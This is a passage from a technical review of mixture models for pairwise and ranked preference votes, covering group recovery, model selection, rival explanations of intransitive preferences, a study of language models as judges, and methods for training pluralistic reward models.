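Aledo and colleagues tested their method on 36 simulated tables with 12 or 24 items and two to four groups. Each table pooled 1,000 rankings scattered around the groups' central orderings. With little scatter, the method recovered the groups' weights almost exactly. In one case with three groups, the true and estimated weights were both 57%, 29% and 14%.

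When rankings varied more within their groups, the estimated weights could be far from the true values. In one case, four groups each had a true weight of 25% and no ranking differed from its group's centre on more than four of the 66 pairs, but the best solution found had weights of 38%, 25%, 25% and 11%. In a noisier case, true weights of 57%, 29% and 14% were estimated as 44%, 40% and 16%. Aledo and colleagues conclude that the method accurately recovers the true proportions when it has the right number of groups, but these cases show that accuracy also depends on how much the rankings vary within each group. Their results tables report only weights and fit, not how close the estimated orderings came to the true ones.

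The exact method handled 12 items and two groups in under 21 seconds. With four groups, it failed to prove within four hours that it had found the best solution in 12 of 18 cases. The alternating method took about two minutes at most on 12 items and about two hours at most on 24. For every 24-item table, its result was at least as good as the exact method's after four hours.

They then applied the alternating method to 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi, using only the pooled share for each of the 45 pairs. With four orderings, the mixture's shares differed from the observed ones by 2.7 percentage points on average.

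| Weight | First three | Last |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | Fatty tuna, tuna, tuna roll | Sea urchin |
| 31% | Fatty tuna, sea urchin, egg | Cucumber roll |
| 18% | Sea urchin, cucumber roll, tuna | Fatty tuna |
| 11% | Salmon roe, shrimp, sea eel | Squid |

Aledo and colleagues describe the 18% group as a counterweight to the dominant preference. Its two favourites, sea urchin and cucumber roll, are the bottom two in the 41% group, and its least favourite is that group's favourite. Some people may really have these tastes, but the same pattern would appear if many people only loosely followed the majority ranking. The 41% group never places cucumber roll above fatty tuna, so another group has to account for the votes that do.

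The complete rankings could help settle this. For example, they could show whether about 18% of people put fatty tuna last, or whether people who love sea urchin also rank cucumber roll highly. Aledo and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the close fit shows that four orderings can summarise the table, but not that four such groups of people exist.

### Which method to use

| Method | Votes needed | How a group behaves | Cost | Typical failure |
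|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation-maximization | Linked | Shares one set of Bradley–Terry scores | Low per run, but needs many starts | Stops at a poor solution |
| Net wins or principal components | Linked, with many votes per rater | Shares one set of scores, plus independent noise | Low | Confuses groups when votes are few or noisy |
| Bayesian Mallows mixture | Linked, but can be sparse | Has personal rankings scattered around a centre, and makes mistakes | High | Priors have a strong influence in small samples |
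| Mixture Linear Ordering Problem | Pooled table | Follows one ordering without error | High with many items or groups | Mistakes noise for extra groups |

For a large set of linked votes, a sensible approach is to sort the raters by net wins or principal components, use the result as one starting point for expectation-maximization, and add many random starts. The Bayesian Mallows mixture is better suited to a few dozen raters with incomplete votes, especially if the analyst wants to estimate individual rankings and their uncertainty. This model is worth rerunning with a different prior for the weights to see whether the groups change.

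The analyst could also fit a Bradley–Terry mixture to a pooled table. This model allows for errors within groups, but the fitted groups are sensitive to the assumed shape of the noise. Before relying on either kind of pooled fit, the analyst should collect a few linked votes on pairs where the proposed groups disagree, to check that the preferences in each group occur together.

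## Choosing the number of groups and checking rival explanations

Adding a group never makes a mixture's best fit worse, because the new group can copy an existing one or take a weight of zero. A better fit alone is therefore not a reason to add a group. The analyst also needs to know whether the extra group helps predict new votes, and whether a model without groups would predict them just as well.

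### Held-out votes and held-out pairs

The most direct way to choose the number of groups is cross-validation. The analyst hides part of the data, fits mixtures with one, two, three or more groups to the rest, and compares how well they predict the hidden part, though the result depends on what they hide.

If the analyst hides votes at random, nearly every pair keeps some votes in the fitted data, so a model can predict the hidden votes well by reproducing each pair's observed share. In the running example, a mixture of three orderings would predict hidden votes better than Bradley–Terry, but so would a list of the three observed shares, which contains no groups.

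Hiding every vote on some of the pairs is a harder test, because the model has to predict each hidden pair from the two items' results against other items. Makhijani and Ugander point out that a model with a separate parameter for each pair has no basis for such predictions. The test needs many items. With only three, if A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 75%, C could beat A in anywhere from 0% to 55% of votes under a mixture. With 50 items, A and C each have 48 other opponents, and the results against them can narrow that range.

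If the votes are linked, the analyst can hide some of each rater's votes, use the rest to estimate the rater's group, and predict the hidden ones. A mixture with lasting groups should predict the hidden votes better than any model of the pooled shares, because it can make different predictions for different raters on the same pair.

Researchers who look for groups in networks also work with data on pairs. *Modeling homophily and stochastic equivalence in symmetric relational data* (2007) uses cross-validation, dividing the pairs into five sets and predicting each set from the other four. *Comparison of Cross-Validation Methods for Stochastic Block Models* (2016) found that using at least ten sets improved accuracy, and that the Akaike information criterion, a common alternative to cross-validation, was poor at recovering the true number of groups.

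### Information criteria

An information criterion uses all the data and charges a penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = −2 log L + q log N,

where L is the likelihood, q is the number of free parameters and N is the number of independent observations. The lowest value wins. For 50 items, another Bradley–Terry group adds 49 free scores and one weight. With 1,000 raters the penalty rises by 50 × log 1,000 = 345, so the new group has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 173. The Akaike criterion charges only 2 per parameter, so a rise of 50 is enough.

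For linked votes, N should be the number of raters, since the model assigns raters, not individual votes, to groups. If each of the 1,000 raters casts 30 votes and the analyst sets N to the number of votes instead, BIC's threshold rises from 173 to 258.

*Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) compares several criteria on simulated rankings of six items by 1,000 raters. With four equal groups and 16% of the rankings incomplete, BIC selected the right number of groups in 66% of data sets. The deviance information criterion, which estimates the number of parameters from the gap between the average fit and the best fit, did so in 81%. A nonparametric mixture, which sets no limit on the number of groups, did so in 50%. When 70% of the rankings were incomplete, the figures fell to 55%, 72% and 37%. Real data are likely to be harder, because the simulated rankings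 came from the same kind of model as the fitted ones and were designed to have well-separated groups.

The criteria may also fail to identify a best number of groups. In a worked example in *PLMIX* (2016), a guide to software for such mixtures, every criterion kept improving as the number of groups rose from one to three, the largest number tried.

### Priors on the number of groups

A Bayesian analysis can treat the number of groups as unknown. A popular prior is the Dirichlet process, which allows unlimited groups but gives most of them very little weight. The first group gets a random fraction of the total weight, the second gets a random fraction of the remainder, and so on. Each fraction averages 1/(1 + γ), where γ is the concentration parameter. With γ = 0.5, the first group gets 67% of the weight on average and the second gets 22%.

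Under this prior, the expected number of groups grows with the amount of data. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, give the formula for N observations:

γ/γ + γ/(γ + 1) + … + γ/(γ + N − 1).

For 10,000 observations, this is about 2.0 groups when γ = 0.1 and 5.6 when γ = 0.5.

In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison proved that with γ fixed, the estimated number of groups does not settle on the true number, however much data there is. The fitted mixtures often contain tiny extra groups, and the case of γ = 1 shows why. The prior probability that all N raters belong to one group is 1/N, slightly lower than the 1/(N − 1) probability that one rater is alone and the others are together. The prior therefore does not discourage splitting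 off one rater, and that rater's votes are rarely enough to rule out the split. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013), they describe an extreme case in which all the data come from one normal distribution, yet the estimated probability of a single group falls to zero.

Estimating γ from the data can solve the problem. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues proved this in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) for certain models with either a single group or groups so far apart that no observation could come from more than one. Bradley–Terry groups never meet the second condition, because every possible set of votes has some probability under every group. Another solution is to put a prior directly on the number of groups, as Pearce and Erosheva do. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) suggests this when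 the true number is known to be finite, and notes that merging small groups after fitting can also help.

These remedies assume that the model describes each group correctly. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that, for a wide class of mixtures, the estimated number of groups grows without limit as data accumulate if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong. If the analyst limits the number, the estimate typically settles at that limit. The theorem does not strictly cover votes on a fixed list of items, because a finite number of groups can reproduce any table that a mixture can produce. But extra groups can still compensate for small errors in the assumed noise, and with more votes, smaller errors are enough to raise the estimate.

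In simulations, Chaumeny and colleagues found that Dirichlet-process mixtures overestimated the number of groups only slightly when the model was right. A wrong model caused much larger overestimates, whichever prior they used, so the choice of prior matters less than whether the noise model is realistic.

### Stability and simulated recovery

The analyst can easily check the number of groups by fitting the same model to 10%, 30% and 100% of the votes. More data can reveal real small groups, but if the number of groups keeps rising and the new ones differ only slightly from the old, they are probably compensating for a poor noise model. The analyst should also refit from different starting points and on random halves of the raters to see whether the same orderings reappear.

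The prior needs a similar check. Pearce and Erosheva found eight groups in the sushi data, using both ratings and rankings, but the prior they had chosen to keep the number moderate also had an average of eight. The agreement may be a coincidence, since 5,000 people provide a lot of data. Refitting with a prior average of three or fifteen groups would show how much the prior matters.

Even a well-supported group may be very small. When Pearce and Erosheva analysed a grant panel of 17 reviewers, the data strongly supported two groups, one of 16 reviewers and one of a single dissenter. The funder might want to know why that reviewer disagreed, but one reviewer is weak evidence of how common the view is.

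Simulation shows whether the method could have found the groups. The analyst generates votes from a known mixture, with as many items and votes as the real data, and fits the model to them. The simulated groups should be about as similar to each other as the groups fitted to the real data, because groups that agree on most items are harder to separate.

### Seven language models on four tasks

Chawla and colleagues combine a Dirichlet process with the test on hidden pairs. Seven language models judged 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars, which also supplied human votes.

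The share that group k gives to item i over item j is

p_k(i,j) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_k(i) − θ_k(j)),

where σ is the logistic function, θ_k(i) is item i's score in group k, and α_k is the probability that the group tosses a coin instead of using its scores. The coin toss allows for answers picked at random. With a score gap of 2, the better item's share is 0.88 without coin tosses and 0.80 if α_k = 0.2. The pooled share is the weighted average over groups, with at most five groups. Chawla and colleagues keep the concentration parameter fixed, so the concern about extra groups applies.

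They summarise the weights w_k by an effective number of groups,

exp(−Σ w_k log w_k).

The effective number of groups equals K when K groups have equal weight. The running example, with weights of 45%, 30% and 25%, has 2.9 effective groups, while weights of 90%, 5% and 5% give only 1.5. Asterisks in the table of results mark where the fitting algorithm converged poorly.

| Rater | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
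|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The effective number depends only on the weights, so it doesn't count distinct orderings. Two groups with the same ordering count as two if one has larger score gaps than the other. The values near 5 are also hard to interpret, because the model allows at most five groups and a poor noise model could push the estimate to that limit.

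The 95% intervals are narrow, for example 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1 on the Moral Machine, but they depend on the model being correct. They may also leave out differences between separate fits. For Qwen 2.5 on city populations, the main table gives 3.03 effective groups and an appendix gives about 4.

Chawla and colleagues tested recovery on simulated votes from one, two, three and five groups. The correlation between true and estimated scores was 1.00 with one group and 0.95 with five, where most of the error was in the smallest groups. They conclude that recovery is reliable up to four groups, although the reported simulations don't include four. Recovery failed when coin tosses dominated, or when there were many groups with highly correlated scores. Chawla and colleagues expect different ethical systems to agree on most dilemmas, so correlated scores are realistic. Four of the fits in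 the table have more than four effective groups, so their details are the least trustworthy.

### Do the groups explain the violations?

The bootstrap test rejected a single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise, even when the wording and presentation order were fixed. On the Moral Machine, for instance, GPT-OSS would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly prefers to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

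With so many votes, even tiny violations can be statistically significant. The average shortfall for Qwen 3.6 on city populations was only 0.0002 larger than in simulations of a single ordering, while for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine it was 0.092 larger.

More seriously, the mixture often fails to explain the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number of groups is 1.00, yet the test still rejects a single ordering. OLMo 3 has one group on half-lives and an excess of 0.077, while GPT-OSS has 3.86 groups on the Moral Machine and an excess of 0.026. A mixture with one group always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because its coin tosses move every share towards one half in the same proportion. Either the test rejects too easily when scores are widely spread, or something other than a few groups is causing these violations.

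Predictions for hidden pairs give the mixture more support. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five sets, hid each set in turn, and compared how well three models predicted its vote shares: ordinary Bradley–Terry, Bradley–Terry with coin tosses, and a mixture of up to five groups. The mixture did at least as well as both alternatives in most cases. It improved predictions most on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

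Chawla and colleagues say the gains are small because the fits for jokes and city populations are close to a single group. Their table contradicts this for several models, including OLMo 3, which has 4.86 effective groups on city populations. So a large effective number of groups doesn't guarantee better predictions. The comparison is also only between one group and up to five, so it doesn't show whether two or three would have done as well.

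### The human votes on the Moral Machine

The human votes split into three groups with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest group tends to spare children and pregnant women and to sacrifice executives and criminals. The second tends to spare doctors, executives and people who obey the law, and to sacrifice children and pregnant women. Chawla and colleagues call these views "vulnerability-protective" and "status-protective", and do not interpret the smallest group.

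Gemma 4's single ordering resembles that of the largest human group, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3's two main groups resemble neither of the two larger human groups, and the two models' overall rankings have a correlation of only 0.06. Chawla and colleagues conclude that Gemma 4 "succeeds at alignment" where Gemma 3 did not. But they count agreement with the largest group as success, even though they estimate that 41% of human choices come from the other two groups.

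The analysis pools the human votes and draws a group separately for each one, so the 59% describes votes, not people. The theorem that pooled votes identify two groups does not cover three. Linking each person's votes would directly test whether the groups are lasting. If they are, people who spare an executive over a child should also tend to spare a doctor over a pregnant woman.

Comparing groups across models is similarly difficult. Chawla and colleagues found models with similar overall rankings whose groups disagreed, and models with different overall rankings whose groups agreed. Two models with five groups each give 25 pairs of groups to compare, so some strong agreements could arise by chance. It would help to know how often such agreements appear in groups from simulated votes.

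### Denver and other factual errors

The factual questions have right answers, so a split between groups on these questions is unlikely to reflect different values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1's groups, with weights of 29% and 12%, rank it third among the 50 cities, nearly level with New York. The largest group ranks it 41st. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong stochastic transitivity, while the task average is 5.7%. Qwen 2.5 shows the same pattern for Louisville.

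Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral task. The distinction makes sense, but it doesn't come from the fitted model, where both kinds of disagreement appear as groups with different scores. The researchers tell them apart by knowing what the questions are about. A model could also make item-specific errors on moral questions, for example by misreading "executive" in some answers.

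If two groups differ only on Denver, the mixture is equivalent to one ordering in which Denver has an uncertain score and every other city has a fixed one. It is more natural to call this noise in one item than two systems of belief. A mixture is also inefficient when many cities have such errors. If ten cities each have two possible positions and the errors are independent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far more than five groups can represent. A model with extra noise for each uncertain city would need only a few more parameters per city.

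The analyst can check whether the model misjudges several items in the same answers. If DeepSeek-R1 overrates Denver and Detroit together, a group is a reasonable description, but if it overrates them independently, noise in each item is a better one. Asking the model to rank several cities in one answer would help distinguish these cases.

### Correlated noise

People in the mood for chocolate may rate every chocolate bar higher than usual. This correlates the noise in those items' scores, which can violate strong stochastic transitivity even if there are no distinct groups of raters.

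Suppose A and B are chocolate bars and C is fruit, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Each has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in A and B has a correlation of 0.95. Most of the noise cancels when someone compares the two bars, so A beats B with probability 0.83. It doesn't cancel in comparisons with fruit, so B beats C with probability 0.58 and A beats C with probability 0.66. The strong form fails because 0.66 is less than 0.83.

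Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correlated noise from multiple groups without modelling the correlations, and they don't fit such a model. Correlated noise amounts to a mixture of many orderings, so the practical question is whether votes come from a few distinct orderings or from tastes that vary continuously.

A majority cycle would be evidence against correlated normal noise, which always satisfies weak transitivity. Without a cycle, the analyst needs many votes traceable to each rater to tell distinct groups from continuous variation. Distinct groups should appear as separate clusters of raters, and continuous variation as a single cloud. An analyst with only pooled votes can at least compare how well the models predict held-out pairs. Adding one shared source of noise to a single-ordering model takes about one parameter per item, roughly the same as adding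 a group.

### Majority votes over attributes

Makhijani and Ugander's majority-vote model describes a rater who chooses whichever item wins on most of several attributes. Each item has three scores, one per attribute. If item i beats item j on the three attributes with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, it wins at least two with probability

q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃.

Suppose three attributes rank the items CAB, ABC and BCA, with Bradley–Terry noise and score gaps of 2.2 between neighbouring items. A then beats B with probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.01 on the three attributes, and the same probabilities apply in a different order to B over C and C over A. If raters each pick one attribute at random, as in a mixture, the expected share of votes for A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.60 each. If they instead follow the majority of the attributes, each share is 0.81. The three majority shares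 sum to about 2.44, well above the limit of 2 for any mixture of orderings.

Makhijani and Ugander prove that their model can produce cycles of any length with shares as close to 1 as desired. Shares that significantly violate the triangle inequality would therefore favour this model over a mixture, unless uneven error rates could explain them. If the shares satisfy the inequality, both models may fit.

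The majority-vote model has three scores per item, so it has almost exactly as many parameters as a mixture of three Bradley–Terry groups. A direct comparison would therefore be easy to interpret, but Makhijani and Ugander did not test a mixture. They compared their model with two others that allow cycles, using election, joke and video-game data. On the jokes, their model's typical prediction error was 0.021, against 0.031 for both alternatives. On the other data sets, its error was within 0.003 of the blade-chest model's.

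A good fit isn't enough to choose between rival explanations. A mixture of orderings can reproduce the elections' pairwise tables exactly, but the majority-vote model also predicts them well. Even in the video-game data, the smallest share in the fitted majority-vote model's strongest cycle was 0.59, which a mixture could also produce.

### The blade-chest model and general preference models

The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims developed for games, gives each item an attack position (its blade), a defence position (its chest) and an overall score γ. The log-odds that A beats B are

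(distance from B's blade to A's chest)² − (distance from A's blade to B's chest)² + γ(A) − γ(B).

An item does well when its blade is close to its opponent's chest and its opponent's blade is far from its own chest. Suppose three items have equal overall scores and their chests are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. If A's blade is at B's chest, B's at C's and C's at A's, the log-odds are 3 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Each of these wins has probability 0.95, well above the two thirds that a mixture allows.

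Makhijani and Ugander report that the model performs well when the positions have many dimensions, but improves only modestly on Bradley–Terry when they have few. With about as many dimensions as items, the model has at least as many parameters as there are pairs and can nearly memorise the table. Testing its predictions on pairs withheld from fitting would reveal this.

General preference models go further and don't assign each item a score. They take a pair of items and return the log-odds that one beats the other. The only requirement is that swapping the items reverses the sign. For language models, the input can be the text of two responses. Such a model can represent any table of shares, including one that a mixture produced, so the fact that it fits a cycle is not evidence against groups. Neither Chawla and colleagues nor Makhijani and Ugander compare a mixture with a general preference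 model.

The table shows what each explanation allows, assuming that groups persist and that the other models draw new noise for every vote.

| Model | Majority cycle | Three shares round a circle above 2 in total | A rater's votes on one pair help predict their votes on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of orderings | possible | impossible | yes |
| Correlated normal noise | impossible | impossible | no |
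| Majority vote over attributes | possible | possible | no |
| Blade-chest | possible | possible | no |
| General preference model | possible | possible | no |

The last column doesn't help with the language models' votes in Chawla and colleagues' study, because each vote is a fresh query and the mixture draws a new group for each one. The triangle inequality would still be a useful check, but they don't report testing it.

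Simulation can show how easily a rival explanation could be mistaken for a mixture. The analyst fits a rival model to the real votes, simulates new votes from it, and fits the mixture to those. If votes from a single ordering with correlated noise regularly produce three groups, finding three groups in the real data is weak evidence that the raters hold three orderings.

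## Training reward models when raters hold different orderings

A chatbot can answer the same prompt in so many ways that most of the pairs raters see are new, and most get only one vote or a few. Such data can hardly show a cycle, even if the raters' preferences contain many. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt and votes on three pairs of them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, needed data sets with several votes on each pair and used four. One of them, HelpSteer2, has only two responses per prompt. Another, MultiPref, has 9,413 pairs for 5,323 prompts, which is fewer than two per prompt on average. In Reddit TL;DR, a collection of summaries, most comparisons have a single vote, and only 3,217 pairs with at least two votes were usable.

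The methods for a fixed list of items can't score new responses, so each group k instead gets a reward function r_k(x, y), which calculates a score from the text of prompt x and response y. The group prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y′)),

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose some raters like long answers and others like short ones. A developer can discover this even if no two raters ever judge the same pair, provided that each rater casts several votes. Raters who choose the longer answer to one prompt will tend to choose it for the next.

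As with any model based on features, this assumes that a rater's tastes carry over from one prompt to another.

### Mixtures trained on pairwise votes

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a chatbot on votes without a separate reward model. It uses the chatbot's own probabilities as the score:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot gives response y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β is a constant the developer chooses. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another, the score gap is 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69, which implies a pairwise share of two thirds. Training adjusts the chatbot until the implied shares fit the votes as closely as possible.

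Chidambaram and colleagues combine DPO with expectation-maximization to infer the groups and train their chatbots together. Each group has its own copy of the chatbot in place of a list of scores. Every round first estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each group, based on the probabilities that the copies imply for that rater's votes. DPO then retrains each copy on all the votes, weighting each vote by the probability that its rater belongs to that copy's group. The objective is still the likelihood of all the votes under the mixture.

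The method produces one chatbot per group, and a further step can merge them into a single chatbot. It accepts choices among three or more responses as well as pairwise votes. In the simulation with three personalities, the three-way choices helped with the two personalities that were exact opposites.

MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), trains separate reward models in a similar loop. It needs pairwise votes labelled by rater. Each round assigns every rater to a single group, the one whose reward model best predicts their votes, and then retrains each model on its own group's votes. The developer then trains one chatbot to maximize the lowest group reward. Halpern and colleagues credit this objective with preventing the majority's views from overriding those of minorities.

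MiCRo, by Shen and colleagues (2025), is designed for vote data without rater labels. It fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry reward models by maximum likelihood and lets the groups' weights depend on the prompt. According to Li and colleagues, it also pulls the weights towards equality. A second stage adjusts the weights using a little extra information about the context. Because votes from the same rater are not linked, the method can identify the groups only from the assumed noise curve and the features of the text.

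PAL, by Chen and colleagues (2025), learns a few prototype preferences and describes each rater as a blend of them, say 70% of one and 30% of another, instead of forcing raters into groups. Fitting the blends requires votes labelled by rater. A new rater needs only enough votes to estimate a handful of blend weights, because the prototypes are already trained.

### Longer rankings and invented last places

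MoPLEx, the method of Li and colleagues, fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce groups to rankings of several responses. They argue that rankings of fewer than 2k responses can't always identify k groups, so pairs may not identify even two. In their simulation, each response is a list of integers, one per group, and each group ranks responses by its own integer. With three or four groups, training on pairs still gave chance-level results after 100,000 pairs.

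But the test combines learning the groups with assigning each ranking to one of them, and a single pair gives little evidence of which group ranked it. If the integers are independent and untied, someone who knew the groups perfectly could assign only 75% of single votes correctly with two groups, 58% with three and 47% with four. Rankings of four responses hardly have this problem, because two groups agree on the full order only 1 time in 24. Accuracy would therefore rise with ranking length even if the groups were already known. The chance-level results are better evidence about whether the groups were learned, because 33% is well below the 58% possible with perfect knowledge of three groups.

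Few data sets contain long rankings, so Li and colleagues lengthen the short ones:

1. For each prompt, generate extra responses with the untrained base model.
2. Place all of them below the responses that raters ranked, in no particular order.
3. Calculate each group's probability for the longer ranking. To save computing time, score only a few responses exactly and estimate the others from how the scores change with the text.
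4. Update the groups by expectation-maximization, with a small set of extra parameters (an adapter) for each group on top of a shared language model.

For a vote for A over B, the probability in step 3 is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + Z) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + Z),

where Z is the sum of e^r over the generated responses.

Li and colleagues assumed that the generated responses deserve last place, without asking raters. They checked this by scoring the responses with a model trained on the existing rankings. The model scored 81% of them below the existing responses and none in the top two, so the assumption had exceptions even by this check. The assumption also supplied most of the preferences in one of the experiments. There, they added 24 generated responses to each pairwise vote, which added 48 assumed preferences to the one that a rater expressed.

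Li and colleagues prove that lengthening the rankings makes the groups identifiable, but the proof relies on how often each generated response would come first or second. The procedure doesn't collect this information because it always puts the generated responses last. In the earlier four-item example, two different populations produce identical pairwise votes. If every rater in both populations puts the same 24 extra items at the bottom, the pairwise votes still can't distinguish the populations. Likewise, as the generated responses' scores fall, Z approaches zero and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry probability for A over B. If the extra responses help, it must be for another reason, perhaps because they help every group's model learn to recognize poor answers.

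The shortcut in step 3 is also less accurate than its reported error suggests. Li and colleagues report average squared relative errors below 5% on their main data set. For the texts furthest from the ones scored exactly, the figure is 4.8%, which corresponds to a typical error of about 22% of the score. Still, exact calculation improved the final ranking accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.6%.

### Scoring criteria and personas in place of raters

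Li and colleagues compared MoPLEx with the other mixtures and with two single models, DPO and LiPO (which learns from ranked lists). In the UltraFeedback data, the groups are four criteria by which an AI model rated responses: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. They kept only examples where the rankings differed between criteria. In the Persona data, the groups are 12 synthetic profiles that differ in age, sex and race. The numbers are percentages.

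| Method | Rankings assigned to the right group, UltraFeedback | The same, Persona | Pairs ranked correctly, UltraFeedback | The same, Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 58.2 | 57.7 |
| LiPO | – | – | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| MiCRo | 26.6 | 19.6 | 57.7 | 53.2 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2 | 18.4 | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| DPO with expectation-maximization | 26.9 | 18.3 | 59.3 | 49.6 |
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 57.1 | 75.0 | 76.4 |

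On UltraFeedback, the three mixtures trained on pairs hardly beat the 25% expected from random assignment. MoPLEx does much better, but the source of its advantage is unclear. Its ranking accuracy was 70.7% without the generated responses and 71.6% with Bradley–Terry in place of Plackett–Luce. Both figures are far higher than those of the other mixtures, so neither change explains most of the gap. A single Plackett–Luce model reached 65.5%, which suggests that having several groups helps.

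The 57.1% for Persona is too high to come from the votes alone. Each test ranking covers one pair and has two possible outcomes, so a method can assign votes on that pair to at most two of the 12 groups. If all the personas judged the same pairs equally often, no method could assign more than 2 in 12 votes (17%) correctly. To reach 57%, the method must be able to recognise a persona from the prompts or responses that persona was shown. That could be useful in a product, but it isn't evidence that pairwise votes reveal 12 orderings.

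The two right-hand columns are not forecasts either, because Li and colleagues use each test ranking to choose the group that explains it best, then check how well that group's model predicts the same ranking. If 12 equally weighted groups each guessed at random on a pair, at least one would agree with the vote 99.98% of the time. Single models are tested without this choice, so the comparison with DPO and LiPO favours the mixtures. Accuracy on Persona rose from 65.2% with four groups to 76.4% with twelve, but this is weak evidence for using more groups, since adding them would raise accuracy under this procedure even if they were meaningless.

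### Matching the split instead of finding the groups

Halpern and colleagues look for any set of reward functions whose preferences on each pair split in the same proportions as the raters' votes, a property they call pairwise calibration. They do not try to recover the raters' true groups, since many different mixtures produce the same votes. The raters can be anonymous, but the training data must contain several votes on each pair.

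Each reward function has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. On each pair it votes outright for the response it scores higher. The predicted share for y over y′ is the total weight of the functions that score y higher, and the calibration error is the average of

(predicted share − raters' share)²

over prompts and pairs of responses. On a single prompt, each reward function acts as an ordering without errors, so the set of functions is a mixture of orderings. In the running example, three functions that rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, with weights of 45%, 30% and 25%, have no calibration error at all.

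The triangle inequality therefore limits what calibration can achieve. If the raters' shares around a cycle of three are 0.90 each, their sum is 2.7, which exceeds the limit of 2. The closest predictions are 0.67 each, which leaves a squared error of 0.054 per pair no matter how many reward functions there are. Halpern and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every rater has consistent preferences, though real votes can violate that assumption. If it holds, the raters' own reward functions would match the split exactly.

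Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is NP-hard, even for one prompt with exactly known shares. An approximate match doesn't need many functions. We can show this by drawing k raters at random and giving their reward functions equal weight. If a share p of all raters prefer y to y′, the share among the k has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of k functions does at least as well as this average. With 25 functions, the error is at most 0.01, a typical gap of 10 percentage points. With eight, it is at most 0.031, or about 18 points. This argument shows that such a set exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, because nobody knows the raters' reward functions.

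The votes add an error that no model can remove. If 70% of all raters prefer a response and four of them vote, the observed share has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3/4 = 0.053. Halpern and colleagues show that this adds the same expected amount to every set's measured error, so comparisons between sets remain valid. However, a measured error of 0.06 could come from a nearly perfect set.

### Removing extreme reward functions

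A calibrated set might include a reward function that almost everyone would reject. To identify such functions, Halpern and colleagues measure how often each one disagrees with a randomly chosen rater on a random pair. They call a function an outlier if its disagreement exceeds β times the lowest achievable disagreement, plus (β + 1)√ε, where ε is the set's calibration error. For any β of at least 2, outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1). Removing them raises the calibration error to at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

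The guarantee is weakest where raters disagree most. In MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best single function disagrees with a random rater on at least 37% of pairs. With β = 3, an outlier would have to disagree on more than 111% of pairs, so no function can be an outlier and the theorem guarantees nothing. Where raters mostly agree, a function that represents a minority can count as an outlier, even though the method is supposed to represent that minority. Suppose 90% of raters hold one set of preferences and 10% hold the exact opposite. A function that represents the minority perfectly disagrees with 90% of raters, nine times the lowest achievable level, so with β = 5 and a small calibration error it counts as an outlier. Removing it changes the predicted split from 90–10 to 100–0.

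### Training one function at a time

Searching for all the reward functions and weights at once would take too much computation. Halpern and colleagues add the functions one by one, starting each from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B:

1. Train a reward function to match the raters' shares.
2. For each pair, subtract the predicted share from the raters' share. The result is the residual.
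3. Train another reward function to fit the residuals.
4. Add it to the set, and choose new weights for all the functions.
5. Repeat until there are eight functions, or until the error on validation data stops falling.

In the running example, the first function would rank the responses ABC. It predicts that 100% of raters prefer A over B, B over C and A over C, but the actual shares are 70%, 75% and 45%. All three residuals are negative, which pushes the second function towards the reverse ordering, CBA. With the best weights, 63% and 37%, the average squared error falls from 0.152 to 0.017. Nobody in the example holds CBA, so a developer would be wrong to read the functions as groups of people.

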